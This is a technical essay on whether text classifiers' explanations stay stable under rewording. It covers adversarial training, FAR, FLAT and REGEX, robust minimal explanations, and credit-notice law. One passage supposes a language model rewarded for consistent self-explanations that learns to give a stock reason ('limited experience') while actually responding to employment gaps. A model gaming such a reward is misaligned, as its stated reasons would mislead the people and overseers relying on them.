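A developer can try to train a classifier whose explanations are stable, which would avoid having to decide how much an unstable explanation matters. Adversarial training makes labels more robust and might also make explanations more stable. If it doesn't, the developer can add explanations to the training objective, or define explanations so that their robustness can be proved.

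### What adversarial training does to explanations

Chen and Ji made the largest set of comparisons. They trained an LSTM, a convolutional network, BERT and DeBERTa (a newer encoder) on film-review sentences, whole film reviews, news stories and questions. They attacked each classifier with TextFooler and PWWS, two algorithms that swap words for synonyms. That gives 32 comparisons between an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one.

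Accuracy under attack rose in all 32 cases. But Kendall's tau between the integrated gradients explanations of the original and altered texts rose in 14, fell in 12 and stayed the same to two decimal places in 6. For BERT and DeBERTa, tau fell in 9 of 16 cases.

These figures mix pairs whose predicted label changed with pairs whose label stayed the same, because Chen and Ji compared explanations for all the test texts and their altered versions. The attacks look for word swaps that change the label. On film-review sentences, the adversarially trained BERT was right only 6% of the time under TextFooler, so most of the pairs probably had different labels.

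Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023), in *DARE*, did hold the labels fixed. They trained encoders on three kinds of medical text:

- patients' reviews of medicines, sorted into five levels of satisfaction;
- research abstracts, each labelled with any of ten "hallmarks" of cancer;
- discharge summaries from intensive care, labelled with diagnosis codes.

Like Ivankay and Rigotti's 2022 search, their attack took its replacement words from a language model and left the predicted labels the same. It changed up to 5% of the words (0.5% in the long discharge summaries).

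They compared ordinary training, adversarial training and a third method, called FAR, which they adapted from work on images. FAR aims at the explanations directly. For each text x and altered version x′, it minimizes

(1 − δ) × L(x′) + δ × d(E(f, x′), E(f, x)),

where L is the classification loss and d is the distance between the two explanations. They set δ to 0.85 for the cancer abstracts and 0.7 for the drug reviews. The explainer during training was always integrated gradients.

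The results below are average cosine similarities between the word scores before and after the attack. The similarity is 1 if the scores keep the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly reversed. The explainer DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on the given input with its activity on a neutral reference input.

| Texts | Explainer | Ordinary | Adversarial | FAR |
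|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer abstracts | Integrated gradients | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Cancer abstracts | DeepLIFT | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Cancer abstracts | Attention | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Drug reviews | Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Drug reviews | DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Drug reviews | Attention | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Discharge summaries | Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |

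Adversarial training raised the similarity in 11 of the 12 combinations of texts and explainer, counting the plain gradient as an explainer. The gains were usually small, except for a large one for integrated gradients on the cancer abstracts. FAR did better wherever Ivankay and colleagues report it, but they don't report it for the discharge summaries. FAR needs a lot of computing power because it has to store the calculations from several passes through the network. Its results also varied widely from text to text, with a standard deviation of 0.26 around the average of 0.65.

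In one review of the antidepressant Zoloft, an attack on the ordinary classifier changed "better or happier" to "better or anything", and the explanations before and after the change had a similarity of −0.32. For the adversarially trained classifier, the attack changed "happier" to "stronger", and the similarity was −0.05. For the FAR classifier, it changed "sexual dysfunction" to "nerve dysfunction", and the similarity was 0.79. The reported probability of the correct rating was 1.0 every time.

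On the cancer abstracts, the F1 score on unaltered text fell from 0.82 with ordinary training to 0.78 with adversarial training and 0.73 with FAR. Precision fell from 0.78 with ordinary training to 0.62 with FAR, so roughly 38% of the labels that the FAR classifier assigned were wrong, compared with 22% for the ordinary one. On the drug reviews, adversarial training and FAR both slightly improved accuracy.

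### Whether robust training makes explanations less faithful

These experiments measure stability, not whether robust training makes explanations less faithful. In images, adversarial training often produces features that people find easier to interpret, but Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, warns that it can make explanations less faithful in some other kinds of data.

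The claim is weakly supported for text. For the loss of fidelity, Cresswell cites only a 2025 engineering journal article by Zhou, Song and colleagues, whose title refers to adversarially trained convolutional networks for engineering applications. Cresswell also deliberately collects harmful interactions between goals such as robustness and explainability, while acknowledging that there are beneficial ones, so we can't use the review to judge which are more common.

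Crothers and colleagues adversarially trained 32 text classifiers, covering BERT and RoBERTa, four datasets and four kinds of attack. They measured the fidelity of integrated gradients by hiding the words it ranked highest until the predicted label changed. On unaltered texts, fidelity rose after training for 23 of the classifiers and fell for 9.

The increases were mostly on the two datasets of online comments, where fidelity rose for all 16 classifiers. RoBERTa's fidelity on Civil Comments went from 0.05 to between 0.60 and 0.87. On film reviews and climate tweets, fidelity rose for 7 classifiers and fell for 9, and no change was larger than 0.04.

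These results give no sign of a general loss of faithfulness, but the increases aren't good evidence of a gain either. Before the training, RoBERTa kept its label on almost all of the Civil Comments sample, no matter how many words the researchers hid. Its higher score afterward could mean that the explanations improved, or only that the classifier became more sensitive to missing words.

### FLAT: teaching a model that two words matter equally

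Chen and Ji designed a training method, FLAT, for the fault they saw in Model B, which treated a word and its synonym differently. FLAT doesn't compare explanations during training. It gives every word in the vocabulary an importance score φ between 0 and 1, and makes those scores part of the classifier. The method works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, attack it on the training texts and collect the altered versions.
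2. Add a small network that computes φ for each word from its embedding alone, so that a word has the same importance in every text.
3. During training, keep each word with probability φ and blank it out otherwise. The classifier has to predict the label from the words that remain.
4. Penalize wrong labels on both the original and the altered texts.
5. Penalize any difference in importance between a word and its substitute.
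6. Attack the new classifier and repeat, three to five times in total.

The quantity to minimize is

L_pred + γ Σ |φ(w) − φ(w′)|,

where L_pred is the prediction loss from step 4 and the sum covers every word w that the attack replaced with w′. L_pred also includes a term that rewards uncertainty about which words to keep. This pulls φ towards 0.5 for most words, so that only words with a real effect on the prediction move close to 0 or 1. After training, the classifier no longer blanks words out at random. It multiplies each word's embedding by φ instead.

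In Chen and Ji's illustration, a classifier gives a lot of weight to "fantastic" but little to "marvelous", so its prediction for the altered review relies on the neutral word "movie". Suppose φ is 0.9 for "fantastic", 0.2 for "marvelous" and 0.5 for "movie". "Marvelous" then reaches the classifier at a fifth of its strength, and the penalty for "fantastic" and "marvelous" is 0.7. If training raises φ for "marvelous" to 0.85, the word reaches the classifier at 85% of its strength and the penalty drops to 0.05.

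Giving two words the same importance doesn't guarantee that the network will interpret them the same way. In one of Chen and Ji's examples, an adversarially trained network treated "bad" as negative and "wicked" as positive. Setting φ to 0.9 for both would let the network use both words, but only the prediction loss could train it to assign them the same sentiment.

The results for BERT under TextFooler were:

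| Texts | Accuracy under attack: ordinary | Adversarial | FLAT | Kendall's tau: ordinary | Adversarial | FLAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 12.4% | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| IMDB | 3.8% | 23.3% | 28.4% | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| AG News | 11.8% | 30.7% | 32.3% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| TREC | 37.6% | 40.0% | 55.0% | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

FLAT beat adversarial training on both measures in all 32 comparisons, which covered four kinds of network and two attacks. Accuracy on unaltered texts hardly changed. On SST-2, classifiers trained with FLAT against TextFooler also resisted six other attacks better than classifiers given ordinary or adversarial training. Results with LIME explanations were similar to those with integrated gradients.

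However, these classifiers are still far from robust. FLAT's BERT gets seven of every eight SST-2 sentences wrong under TextFooler, and under the hardest of the six other attacks it is right only 5% of the time. The rise in tau may also be partly a by-product of robustness, since explanations are less likely to change when the predicted label doesn't. To show that FLAT stabilizes explanations apart from its effect on predictions, Chen and Ji would need to report tau for only the pairs whose predicted label stayed the same.

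An experiment that switched off parts of FLAT raises another doubt. For the LSTM on SST-2, accuracy under attack was 17.8% with the full method, 10.0% without the penalty on importance differences, and 8.4% with neither that penalty nor the uncertainty term. The last version should be close to ordinary adversarial training, which scored 12.4% in the main results. If two nearly equivalent methods can differ by four points, FLAT's 5.4-point advantage over adversarial training in this case is less impressive than it looks.

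FLAT also depends on the quality of the synonyms. The penalty pushes pairs such as "treat" and "cure" towards equal importance in every text, even where their meanings differ. A more careful list of synonyms would reduce this problem, but a single score for each word can't reflect that "cure" matters more in some sentences than in others.

### REGEX: robustness plus guided attention

*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) presents REGEX, which combines robust training with a form of self-teaching. The robust training penalizes the classifier for large gradients and when a small change to the embeddings can alter its output a lot. For the self-teaching, REGEX scores the words with integrated gradients, blanks out those with the lowest scores, and pushes the classifier's attention towards the scores on both the full and the shortened text. Training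 takes 2.1 times as long, but using the classifier takes no longer.

Li and colleagues tested REGEX on six datasets of reviews. They measured faithfulness by sufficiency and comprehensiveness, rescaled so that higher is better for both. On SST, integrated gradients improved from 0.41 to 0.49 on sufficiency and from 0.26 to 0.43 on comprehensiveness. DeepLIFT improved more, from 0.42 to 0.71 and from 0.25 to 0.52.

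Some of the other gains have little to do with explanations. On Amazon reviews of musical instruments, the sufficiency of integrated gradients rose from 0.17 to 0.58, but that of randomly chosen words also rose, from 0.16 to 0.52. The classifier had mostly become better at keeping its prediction when given any few words. The lead of integrated gradients over random words grew only from 0.01 to 0.06, and the explanations' comprehensiveness fell from 0.29 to 0.19. The improvement on SST is more convincing, because random words did worse there after the training.

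Removing the robust part of the training did more damage than removing the self-teaching. On SST, DeepLIFT's sufficiency fell from 0.71 to 0.42 without the robust part and to 0.64 without the self-teaching. This suggests that making the model smoother matters more than showing it which words to attend to.

REGEX also made explanations more consistent between training runs. Li and colleagues used an attention-based explainer to repeat the test by Zafar and colleagues on four classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.49 with REGEX and 0.36 without it. Neither test involved rewording the inputs.

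### The smallest set of words that fixes the label

Another approach keeps the classifier unchanged and redefines what counts as an explanation. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny et al., 2021) defines an explanation as a set of words that is enough to guarantee that the label stays the same, whichever nearby words replace the others.

A set of words from a text is a robust explanation if the classifier's label stays the same whenever those words are kept and any or all of the others are replaced with permitted alternatives. The whole text always qualifies, since it leaves nothing to replace, so La Malfa and colleagues give each word a weight and look for the robust explanation with the lowest total weight. If all the weights are equal, this is the smallest set.

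The permitted alternatives for a word come from its k nearest neighbours in the embedding space, where k is typically 8 to 27 in the examples. The method takes the smallest box containing these neighbours and requires the predicted label to stay the same everywhere inside it. As with interval bound propagation, the box includes points that don't correspond to any real word, so the explanation may contain more words than it needs.

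Take the earlier classifier that calls a review positive if it contains "superb" or "moving", and suppose the neighbours of these words include "poor" and "slow". The search for an explanation of "a superb, moving film" could go like this:

1. Try the empty set. A verification program finds that "a poor, slow film" changes the label, so the explanation must include "superb" or "moving".
2. Try "superb" alone. The program proves that no permitted replacement of the other words can change the label.
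3. Stop, because no smaller set works.

The result comes with a proof, which LIME and integrated gradients can't provide. La Malfa and colleagues compared the method with Anchors, which finds words that will probably keep the label the same when the rest of the text is changed at random. For a fully connected network on SST, the words Anchors chose kept the label in 99.6% of random changes on average, but only 12.5% of the explanations still held after a search for the worst-case change, and none did for a convolutional network. The method can repair such an explanation by adding the fewest words needed to make it robust.

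It can also test for a suspected bias if the user bars certain words, such as people's names, from the explanation. If no robust explanation exists without them, changing only those words can change the label. In one example, a classifier's label for a review of *Frida* depended on names such as "Salma Hayek". But that example used k = 375, which allows a very wide range of replacements, so it isn't strong evidence that the names would matter in ordinary use.

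The proof applies to the label and doesn't show that the explanation is stable. For "a superb, moving film", "moving" alone would have been an equally good explanation, and a small change to the text could switch the explanation to it. Rewording the text also brings in new words with their own neighbours, so the original set of words may no longer be enough to guarantee the label.

If a very robust classifier keeps its label under *every* permitted combination of replacements, no word needs to stay fixed, so the smallest explanation is the empty set. This explanation is correct and stable, but it gives the reader no reason for the prediction. Widening the perturbation set adds words to the explanation, but it can easily add too many. When La Malfa and colleagues allowed each embedding to vary by a fixed distance of 0.1 instead of using neighbours, the explanation for "the gorgeously elaborate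 continuation of the lord of the rings" was the entire review.

The main obstacle is computing time, because each candidate set of words needs its own robustness proof and a 25-word text has more than 33 million possible sets. La Malfa and colleagues use shortcuts to avoid trying them all, but one of their two algorithms still takes exponential time in the worst case. They tested 40 texts of up to 100 words on small fully connected and convolutional networks, which are much easier to verify than BERT.

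### Explanations as part of the model

FLAT's importance scores are part of the classifier, since they determine how much of each word gets through. Select-then-predict models go further by having one component choose a few words and a second predict the label from those words alone. The second component therefore cannot use any word outside the explanation.

Li and colleagues tested one such design, FRESH, using DeepLIFT scores from REGEX classifiers to choose the words. With 20% of the words, it reached an F1 score of 87.3 on SST, compared with 89.7 for a REGEX classifier that read the full text. With only 2% of the words, it reached 87.6 on IMDB, compared with 91.3. A company might accept the lower scores to know exactly which words led to the final decision.

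This guarantee doesn't cover how the words are chosen. The first component reads the whole review, so it could classify the review as positive because of the director's name, then pass on "wonderful". The second component would predict "positive" from "wonderful", and the reader wouldn't see that the name had mattered. Rewording the review could also change which words the first component selects, so the design doesn't ensure stability.

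Large language models that write their own explanations have a similar problem. A developer could reward a model for giving the same reason when a question is reworded, but the model could get the reward by learning a stock reason for each kind of answer. For example, a model that always explains rejected job applications by "limited experience" gives a stable explanation, even if it is actually responding to gaps in employment.

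A better training target would reward explanations that correctly predict how the model's answer changes when the input changes. If the model cites limited experience, the developer can add five years of experience to the application and see whether the answer changes. A stock reason would receive less reward because it would often lead to wrong predictions. But the developer still has to choose which changes to test, and the model could learn to explain those well and others badly.

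The methods tested above were developed on much smaller models. The three classifiers in *DARE*, for example, have 108 to 149 million parameters. FAR and REGEX also need access to a model's gradients, which a company that rents a language model usually doesn't have.

### Steadier explanations from the same computation

The main objection to all these training methods is that they can make explanations more stable without changing how the model reaches its labels. A small example shows that this is possible for integrated gradients.

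Let x₁ be 1 if a review contains "clever" and 0 if it doesn't, and let x₂ do the same for "cinema". A classifier computes

f = 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂.

For a review with both words, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives "clever" 0.4 and "cinema" 0.6. The neutral word ranks first, which would worry a tester. Now add a second term:

f* = 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ + 1.2x₁x₂(1 − x₂).

The new term is zero whenever x₂ is 0 or 1, so f* gives every possible review the same score as f. But integrated gradients also uses points between the baseline and the review, where x₂ is a fraction and the new term isn't zero. The term adds 0.2 to the attribution for "clever" and subtracts 0.2 from the attribution for "cinema", so "clever" now ranks first.

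The classifier relies on "cinema" as much as before, and only the explanation has improved. Training that rewards matching explanations could in principle cause this, because real words occupy only scattered points in the embedding space and the network can behave differently between them. Leave-one-out occlusion would reveal the problem, since it uses only real reviews and still gives "clever" 0.4 and "cinema" 0.6.

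Nobody has shown that FAR does this, and some of its results suggest a broader change. Although the training used only integrated gradients, explanations from DeepLIFT, attention and the plain gradient also became more stable. But all of these methods use the network's internals. Ivankay and colleagues did no tests on real texts with an explainer that uses only the model's outputs. They also state that stability was the only aspect of faithfulness they examined, and that they assumed, without testing it, that their explainers reflect the model's behaviour to some extent.

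The objection applies less to FLAT. FLAT doesn't train on the explanations that Chen and Ji used to evaluate it, the results also held for LIME, and the classifiers resisted attacks that were not used in training. Since training changed the labels the classifiers assigned, it must also have changed something in their computation.

REGEX's results on new kinds of text are less encouraging. Li and colleagues trained classifiers on one dataset, such as film reviews, and tested them on others, such as Yelp. REGEX scored lower than ordinary training in 9 of 12 tests, mostly by small margins. If REGEX gave classifiers better reasons for their labels, we might expect it to score higher.

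Even when training for stability really changes a model's computation, it can make the model worse. A toxicity classifier that flags every comment containing "Muslim" already has stable explanations, so FAR would change it little. FLAT's penalty applies only to words that the attack replaces, and "Muslim" may never be one of them. A classifier that weighs the tone of many words would probably incur a larger penalty. Training for stability could therefore favour shortcuts that rewording doesn't affect, much as training for robustness did in the example by Tramèr and colleagues.

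A convincing answer to the objection would need an experiment with a known shortcut. Researchers could plant one in the training data, then train two groups of classifiers to be equally accurate under attack, with an explanation penalty in only one group. They would check three things:

- whether occlusion, which played no part in the training, also gives more stable explanations in the group with the penalty;
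- whether that group makes fewer errors on contrast sets and on texts without the shortcut;
- whether its explanations still reveal the shortcut in classifiers that rely on it.

If the group with the penalty did better only on the explainer used in training, the objection would be right. If its explanations also stopped revealing the shortcut, the training would have done harm by removing a warning without fixing the fault.

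## How to weigh robustness and explanations for a given use

Until someone runs such an experiment, people who use text classifiers have to decide how much an unstable explanation should count. They can treat the instability as evidence and ask how much more often it occurs in faulty models than in sound ones. They don't need to settle whether robustness or explanations deserve more trust in general.

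### Instability as evidence

Suppose a classifier has passed its robustness tests, and its testers think there is still a 10% chance that it relies on a shortcut. They then find that its explanations are unstable. If S means that the model relies on a shortcut and U means that its explanations are unstable, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability:

P(S | U) = P(U | S) P(S) / [P(U | S) P(S) + P(U | not S) P(not S)].

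To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 100 of 1,000 classifiers like this one rely on a shortcut and the other 900 are sound. If explanations are unstable for 60% of the shortcut models and 50% of the sound ones, 510 models have unstable explanations, and 60 of those rely on a shortcut. Finding unstable explanations then raises the chance that a model relies on a shortcut only from 10% to about 12%. If explanations are unstable for only 10% of the sound models, the chance rises to 60/150, or 40%.

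The likelihood ratio is the rate of instability in shortcut models divided by the rate in sound ones. Observing instability multiplies the odds that a model relies on a shortcut by this ratio, so a ratio of 6 turns odds of 1 to 9 into 6 to 9.

| Unstable among shortcut models | Unstable among sound models | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a shortcut if unstable | Chance of a shortcut if stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
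| 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 12% | 8% |
| 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% | 5% |
| 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 4% | 15% |

How much weight to give an unstable explanation therefore depends on how well instability distinguishes shortcut models from the other kind. Knowing that most shortcut models have unstable explanations isn't enough to set that weight, because that is true in both of the first two rows.

In the last row, instability makes a shortcut less likely. This could happen if most shortcuts resembled the toxicity classifier's reliance on "Muslim", which synonym swaps don't change, while most sound models relied on several words of praise and shifted between them. We can't assume that instability suggests a shortcut without some idea of which pattern is more common.

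Noise from the explainer pushes the ratio towards 1. Suppose the true rates of unstable explanations are 60% in models with a shortcut and 10% in models without one, but LIME's random sampling also makes explanations look unstable in 40% of models of either kind. The observed rates are then 76% and 46%, and an unstable explanation raises the chance of a shortcut to only 16%, compared with 40% without the noise.

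Testers also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If two independent warnings each had a likelihood ratio of 6, their combined ratio would be 36, which would raise the chance from 10% to 80%. But warnings from explainers that share a weakness, such as LIME and Kernel SHAP, aren't independent, and neither are twenty unstable explanations from one classifier.

A company could estimate how often explanations are unstable in models with and without a shortcut by training 20 classifiers with a planted shortcut and 20 without, keeping only designs that pass its robustness tests. This sample would be large enough to distinguish a rate of 60% from 10%, but not from 50%. If 12 of 20 models had unstable explanations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. Planted shortcuts may also differ from the ones classifiers learn on their own.

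Whether a given probability of a shortcut justifies an investigation depends on how much harm an undetected shortcut would do. Suppose an investigation takes one week and would certainly find the shortcut, and missing it would do harm equivalent to losing five weeks of work. If the probability is 12%, investigating saves 0.6 weeks on average, which is less than the week it takes. At 40%, it saves two weeks, so it is worth doing. If the model decides who gets a loan, an undetected shortcut could do so much harm that even the original 10% would justify an investigation.

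### Acting on predictions in bulk

A company might use a classifier to send 10,000 complaints a week to the right department. It gains or loses only through the classifier's labels, so they should take priority over the explanations. The best evidence of the labels' accuracy is a random sample of real complaints that people have labelled. If the classifier gets 20 of 400 wrong, its error rate is about 5%, give or take two percentage points.

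An unstable explanation gives little reason to revise that estimate. If the classifier relies on a shortcut, the shortcut could already cause errors in the sample as often as it does in ordinary complaints. Robustness tests add information about wordings missing from the sample. The estimate and the tests together supply part of the record of reliability that Durán and Jongsma ask for.

The estimate becomes unreliable when the complaints change, for instance because the company launches a product or opens in another country. The newsgroup classifier failed this way when Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to ordinary web pages. Unstable explanations are therefore a reason to label new samples more often, though not to ignore the labels in the meantime.

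An average can also hide errors that fall on a small group, such as customers writing in a second language. Sampling that group separately solves this, again without post-hoc explanations.

### Finding faults before release

Before release, a false alarm usually leads to only one extra test, so testers can reasonably follow up fairly weak warnings. They should base their conclusions on the result of the follow-up test and use the explanation to suggest what to test.

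As with "clever" and "cinema", the words that an unstable explanation brings up are more useful for this than the fact that it changed. Suppose the top word changes in 470 of 1,000 reworded reviews. Testing each change would take a long time, but perhaps only 30 of them bring up a word with no obvious bearing on the label, and those 30 may involve just eight different words. The testers then have eight hypotheses to check. (These figures are again illustrative.)

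Testers should also read some of the explanations that stay the same when the input is reworded, because a model can rely on the same shortcut in every version. Explanations can also miss a shortcut that nobody suspects, so the test plan should include contrast sets and swaps of group names whatever the explanations show.

### Giving a person reasons for a decision

When an organization owes someone a reason for a decision, the accuracy of the explanation matters most, and a robust prediction can't make up for a bad explanation. US consumer credit law is an example. The Federal Reserve Board and FTC's *Fair Credit Reporting Risk-Based Pricing Regulations* (2011) explain that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that denies an application to disclose the principal reasons. Lenders do this in an adverse action notice.

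A federal rule, Regulation B, puts the Act into effect, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official interpretation of the rule. The Act protects lenders from civil liability when they follow that interpretation in good faith, according to CFPB's *Supplement I to Part 1002* (2014). In the passages that Shanklin and colleagues quote, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender uses a scoring system, the reasons may relate only to factors it scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

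Suppose a model rejects a loan applicant mainly because a credit bureau misreported one of her debts, but the rejection notice cites her recent applications for other loans. Even if the model still rejected her under every small change to her file that a tester could think of, the notice would be inaccurate, and she would have no reason to check the debt entry.

According to Shanklin and colleagues, the notices have two purposes, and an inaccurate reason defeats both. Congress expected lenders to be less likely to discriminate if they had to explain their decisions, but this doesn't work if a lender can give an innocent reason for a refusal that depended on a protected characteristic. The notices are also meant to help applicants correct errors and improve their applications.

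The duty to give accurate reasons has no exemption for complex models. The CFPB said so in 2022, then withdrew that guidance in 2025 along with much else. In 2026 it also removed from Regulation B the "effects test", which concerned practices with discriminatory effects. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the duty comes from the statute and the official interpretation, and that these changes left it in place.

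A lender must give accurate reasons, but they need not be stable, so applicants with nearly identical files may receive different ones. However, if the lender runs its explainer twice on the *same* file and gets different reasons, it can't just send whichever came first. When two factors are nearly tied, naming both is safer because the lender must not leave out a principal reason.

The official interpretation also permits more than one way of choosing the reasons. One example method finds the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people at or slightly above the passing score. Another uses the average for all applicants. With the following illustrative points, where more is better, the two methods disagree:

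| Factor | Applicant | Average near the passing score | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 35 | 45 |
| Use of available credit | 15 | 32 | 35 |

The main reason given for refusing an applicant can depend on whom she is compared with, even when the model, the file and the refusal stay the same. Compared with people near the passing score, she is 15 points short on credit history and 17 short on credit use, so credit use comes first. Compared with all applicants, she is 25 points short on credit history and 20 short on credit use, so credit history comes first.

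### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing these notices. It works as follows:

1. Group related inputs into factors that an applicant could understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Use a version of Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score among the factors.
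4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

The choice of reference matters for the same reason as the choice of average. The bank's researchers illustrate the procedure with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every input, but also discuss using the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application, and an applicant needs to know where she fell short of qualifying rather than how she differs from an excellent borrower.

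They are less sure about dividing up joint effects. In their example, a short credit history and high credit use raise the model's estimate of default risk by 4 (in log-odds), but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in the score from correcting this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
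| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. If the applicant's score were 3.5 above the limit, correcting either one alone would not get her approved, but correcting her credit use would. The notice would omit the most useful thing she could check, even though the Shapley shares are exact.

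Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work. If the model applies a penalty when *either* of two factors is bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both would score zero, as happened with "superb" and "moving". Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who ranks reasons by Shapley shares still has to justify doing so for this purpose.

The bank's procedure works on numerical records. A lender that used a text classifier, say on applicants' written accounts of their finances, would need to group words into factors in the same way. For example, "freelance" and "self-employed" could both count as irregular income. The lender should then measure how stable the stated reason is. If the top word changes from "freelance" to "self-employed", the notice stays the same, but if it changes to the applicant's home town, the lender can't yet send either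 reason.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 86* provides a broader right, under which a person can ask an organization for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) gives analysing CVs and assessing loan applications as examples of high-risk uses.

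A table of word scores probably wouldn't satisfy Article 86 by itself, because the organization has to explain the system's role in the whole procedure, presumably including whether a person reviewed the result. Evidence that the model is robust wouldn't satisfy it either, because telling a rejected job applicant that a reworded CV would also have been rejected doesn't explain why they were rejected.

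It is hard to establish when the right takes effect because the AI Omnibus, a law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed some parts of the Act but not others. The recitals published by the Council of the EU (2026) list the reasons for the delay, which include missing technical standards and late appointments of national authorities, and repeat the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the policy organization Future of Privacy Forum, shows that the rules postponed to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems are those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify systems as high-risk and impose duties on their providers and users. Article 86 is not in those sections, so on its face it has applied since August 2026.

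But another amendment seems to remove most of its immediate effect. Under the amended Article 111 of the EU AI Act, operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the Chapter III date are subject to the Act only if the systems' design changes significantly on or after that date. For Annex III systems the date is 2 December 2027, so every such system now in use predates it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. On this reading, few people could rely on Article 86 before December 2027, and a bank could keep using an unchanged older model after that without being subject to Article 86. This is an inference from the wording, and a court or regulator might read the provisions differently.

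*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organization BEUC, calls for official guidelines requiring organizations to give meaningful explanations without being asked, with a right to complain if they don't.

### Explanations from a party with an interest in the outcome

A lender that writes its own notices has a stake in their content. Shanklin and colleagues cite *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) for the point that ambiguity in post-hoc explanations can let providers choose ones that are difficult to contest.

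Every explanation in such a selection can be calculated correctly. A lender with three explainers and four baselines can choose from 12 explanations of the same refusal. If 11 of them rank the applicant's neighbourhood first and one ranks her credit history first, the lender can report the one about credit history. The applicant can't discover the other 11, because she has no access to the model.

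The freedom to choose an explainer also makes a stable explanation less reassuring. In the earlier example, where explanations are unstable for 60% of shortcut models and 10% of sound ones, a stable explanation lowered the chance of a shortcut from 10% to 5%. Now suppose the company tries five explainers and reports one that happens to be stable. If the explainers' results are independent, at least one will be stable about 92% of the time on a shortcut model and almost always on a sound one. The reported stability therefore lowers the chance of a shortcut only from 10% to about 9%.

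An organization can restore most of the explanations' lost value by committing to one explainer, baseline and number of samples before it sees any results, and by letting an outside auditor rerun the explanations. The auditor should also test the stated reasons on the model directly. If the stated reason is a short credit history, lengthening the history in the file should improve the score. Committing in advance prevents the organization from choosing a new method for each applicant, but it doesn't prove that the chosen method is faithful.

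### Learning about the subject matter

Some people explain a model to learn about what the data describe, such as why customers leave or what makes a film popular. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business research studies that used SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the data themselves. One study interpreted SHAP scores as showing which smartphone features customers prefer.

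Wang and colleagues tested how reliable such conclusions are by simulating datasets in which they knew the true relationships. They checked whether the explanations correctly identified the direction of each feature's effect and ranked the features by importance. The explanations often looked accurate on average, but they were reliable only if the model predicted well, and even then some were badly wrong. Among the properties of the data, correlation between features was the main cause of error.

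Correlated features are common in text. Suppose audiences dislike slow films, and the subtitled films in a set of reviews also tend to be slow. One classifier might rely on the word "slow", while another splits the weight between "slow" and "subtitles". Both could be equally accurate and robust. A distributor who wanted to know whether subtitles put people off would draw a different conclusion from each, and rewording the reviews wouldn't settle which is right. The distributor could find out by showing similar audiences the same film with and without subtitles.

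For this use, the decision should rest on evidence from outside the model. Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses and more rigorous methods to test them.

Researchers can train several models that are about equally accurate and treat disagreement between their explanations as a warning sign. In the simulations, explanations were much more likely to match the true relationships, especially the order of importance, when the models agreed on them. Agreement between the models' predictions was less informative.

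These simulations used tables of features, so they don't show that agreement among models works the same way for text. Zafar and colleagues compared explanations between retrained text classifiers, but they had no true relationships to check them against. Wang and colleagues also present agreement as a signal about a whole dataset, so it doesn't guarantee that the explanation of any one text is correct.

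Models can also agree because they share a fault. Many accurate classifiers trained on the newsgroup data might rank "Posting" highly. Their agreement would reflect a real pattern in the collected posts, but it would not be evidence about religion.

The signal has some value for the other uses. Before release, a developer who finds that equally accurate classifiers rely on different words can choose one that doesn't depend on a suspicious word. The signal is of little help with an adverse action notice, which has to describe the one model that made the decision.

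### An order of checks

A tester who finds an unstable explanation can save work by running the easiest checks first and stopping when one accounts for the change. For example, a classifier for urgent complaints flags "My refund from the Leeds branch is late and I am worried", and the explanation ranks "late" as the top word. When the tester changes "late" to "overdue" and "worried" to "anxious", the label stays the same but "Leeds" becomes the top word. The results below are invented for illustration.

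1. **Rerun the explainer on both texts.** "Late" comes first in 19 of 20 runs on the original, and "Leeds" in 18 of 20 on the reworded version, so sampling noise isn't the cause.
2. **Try a second explainer that works differently.** LIME produced the first result, so the tester uses integrated gradients, which shows the same change.
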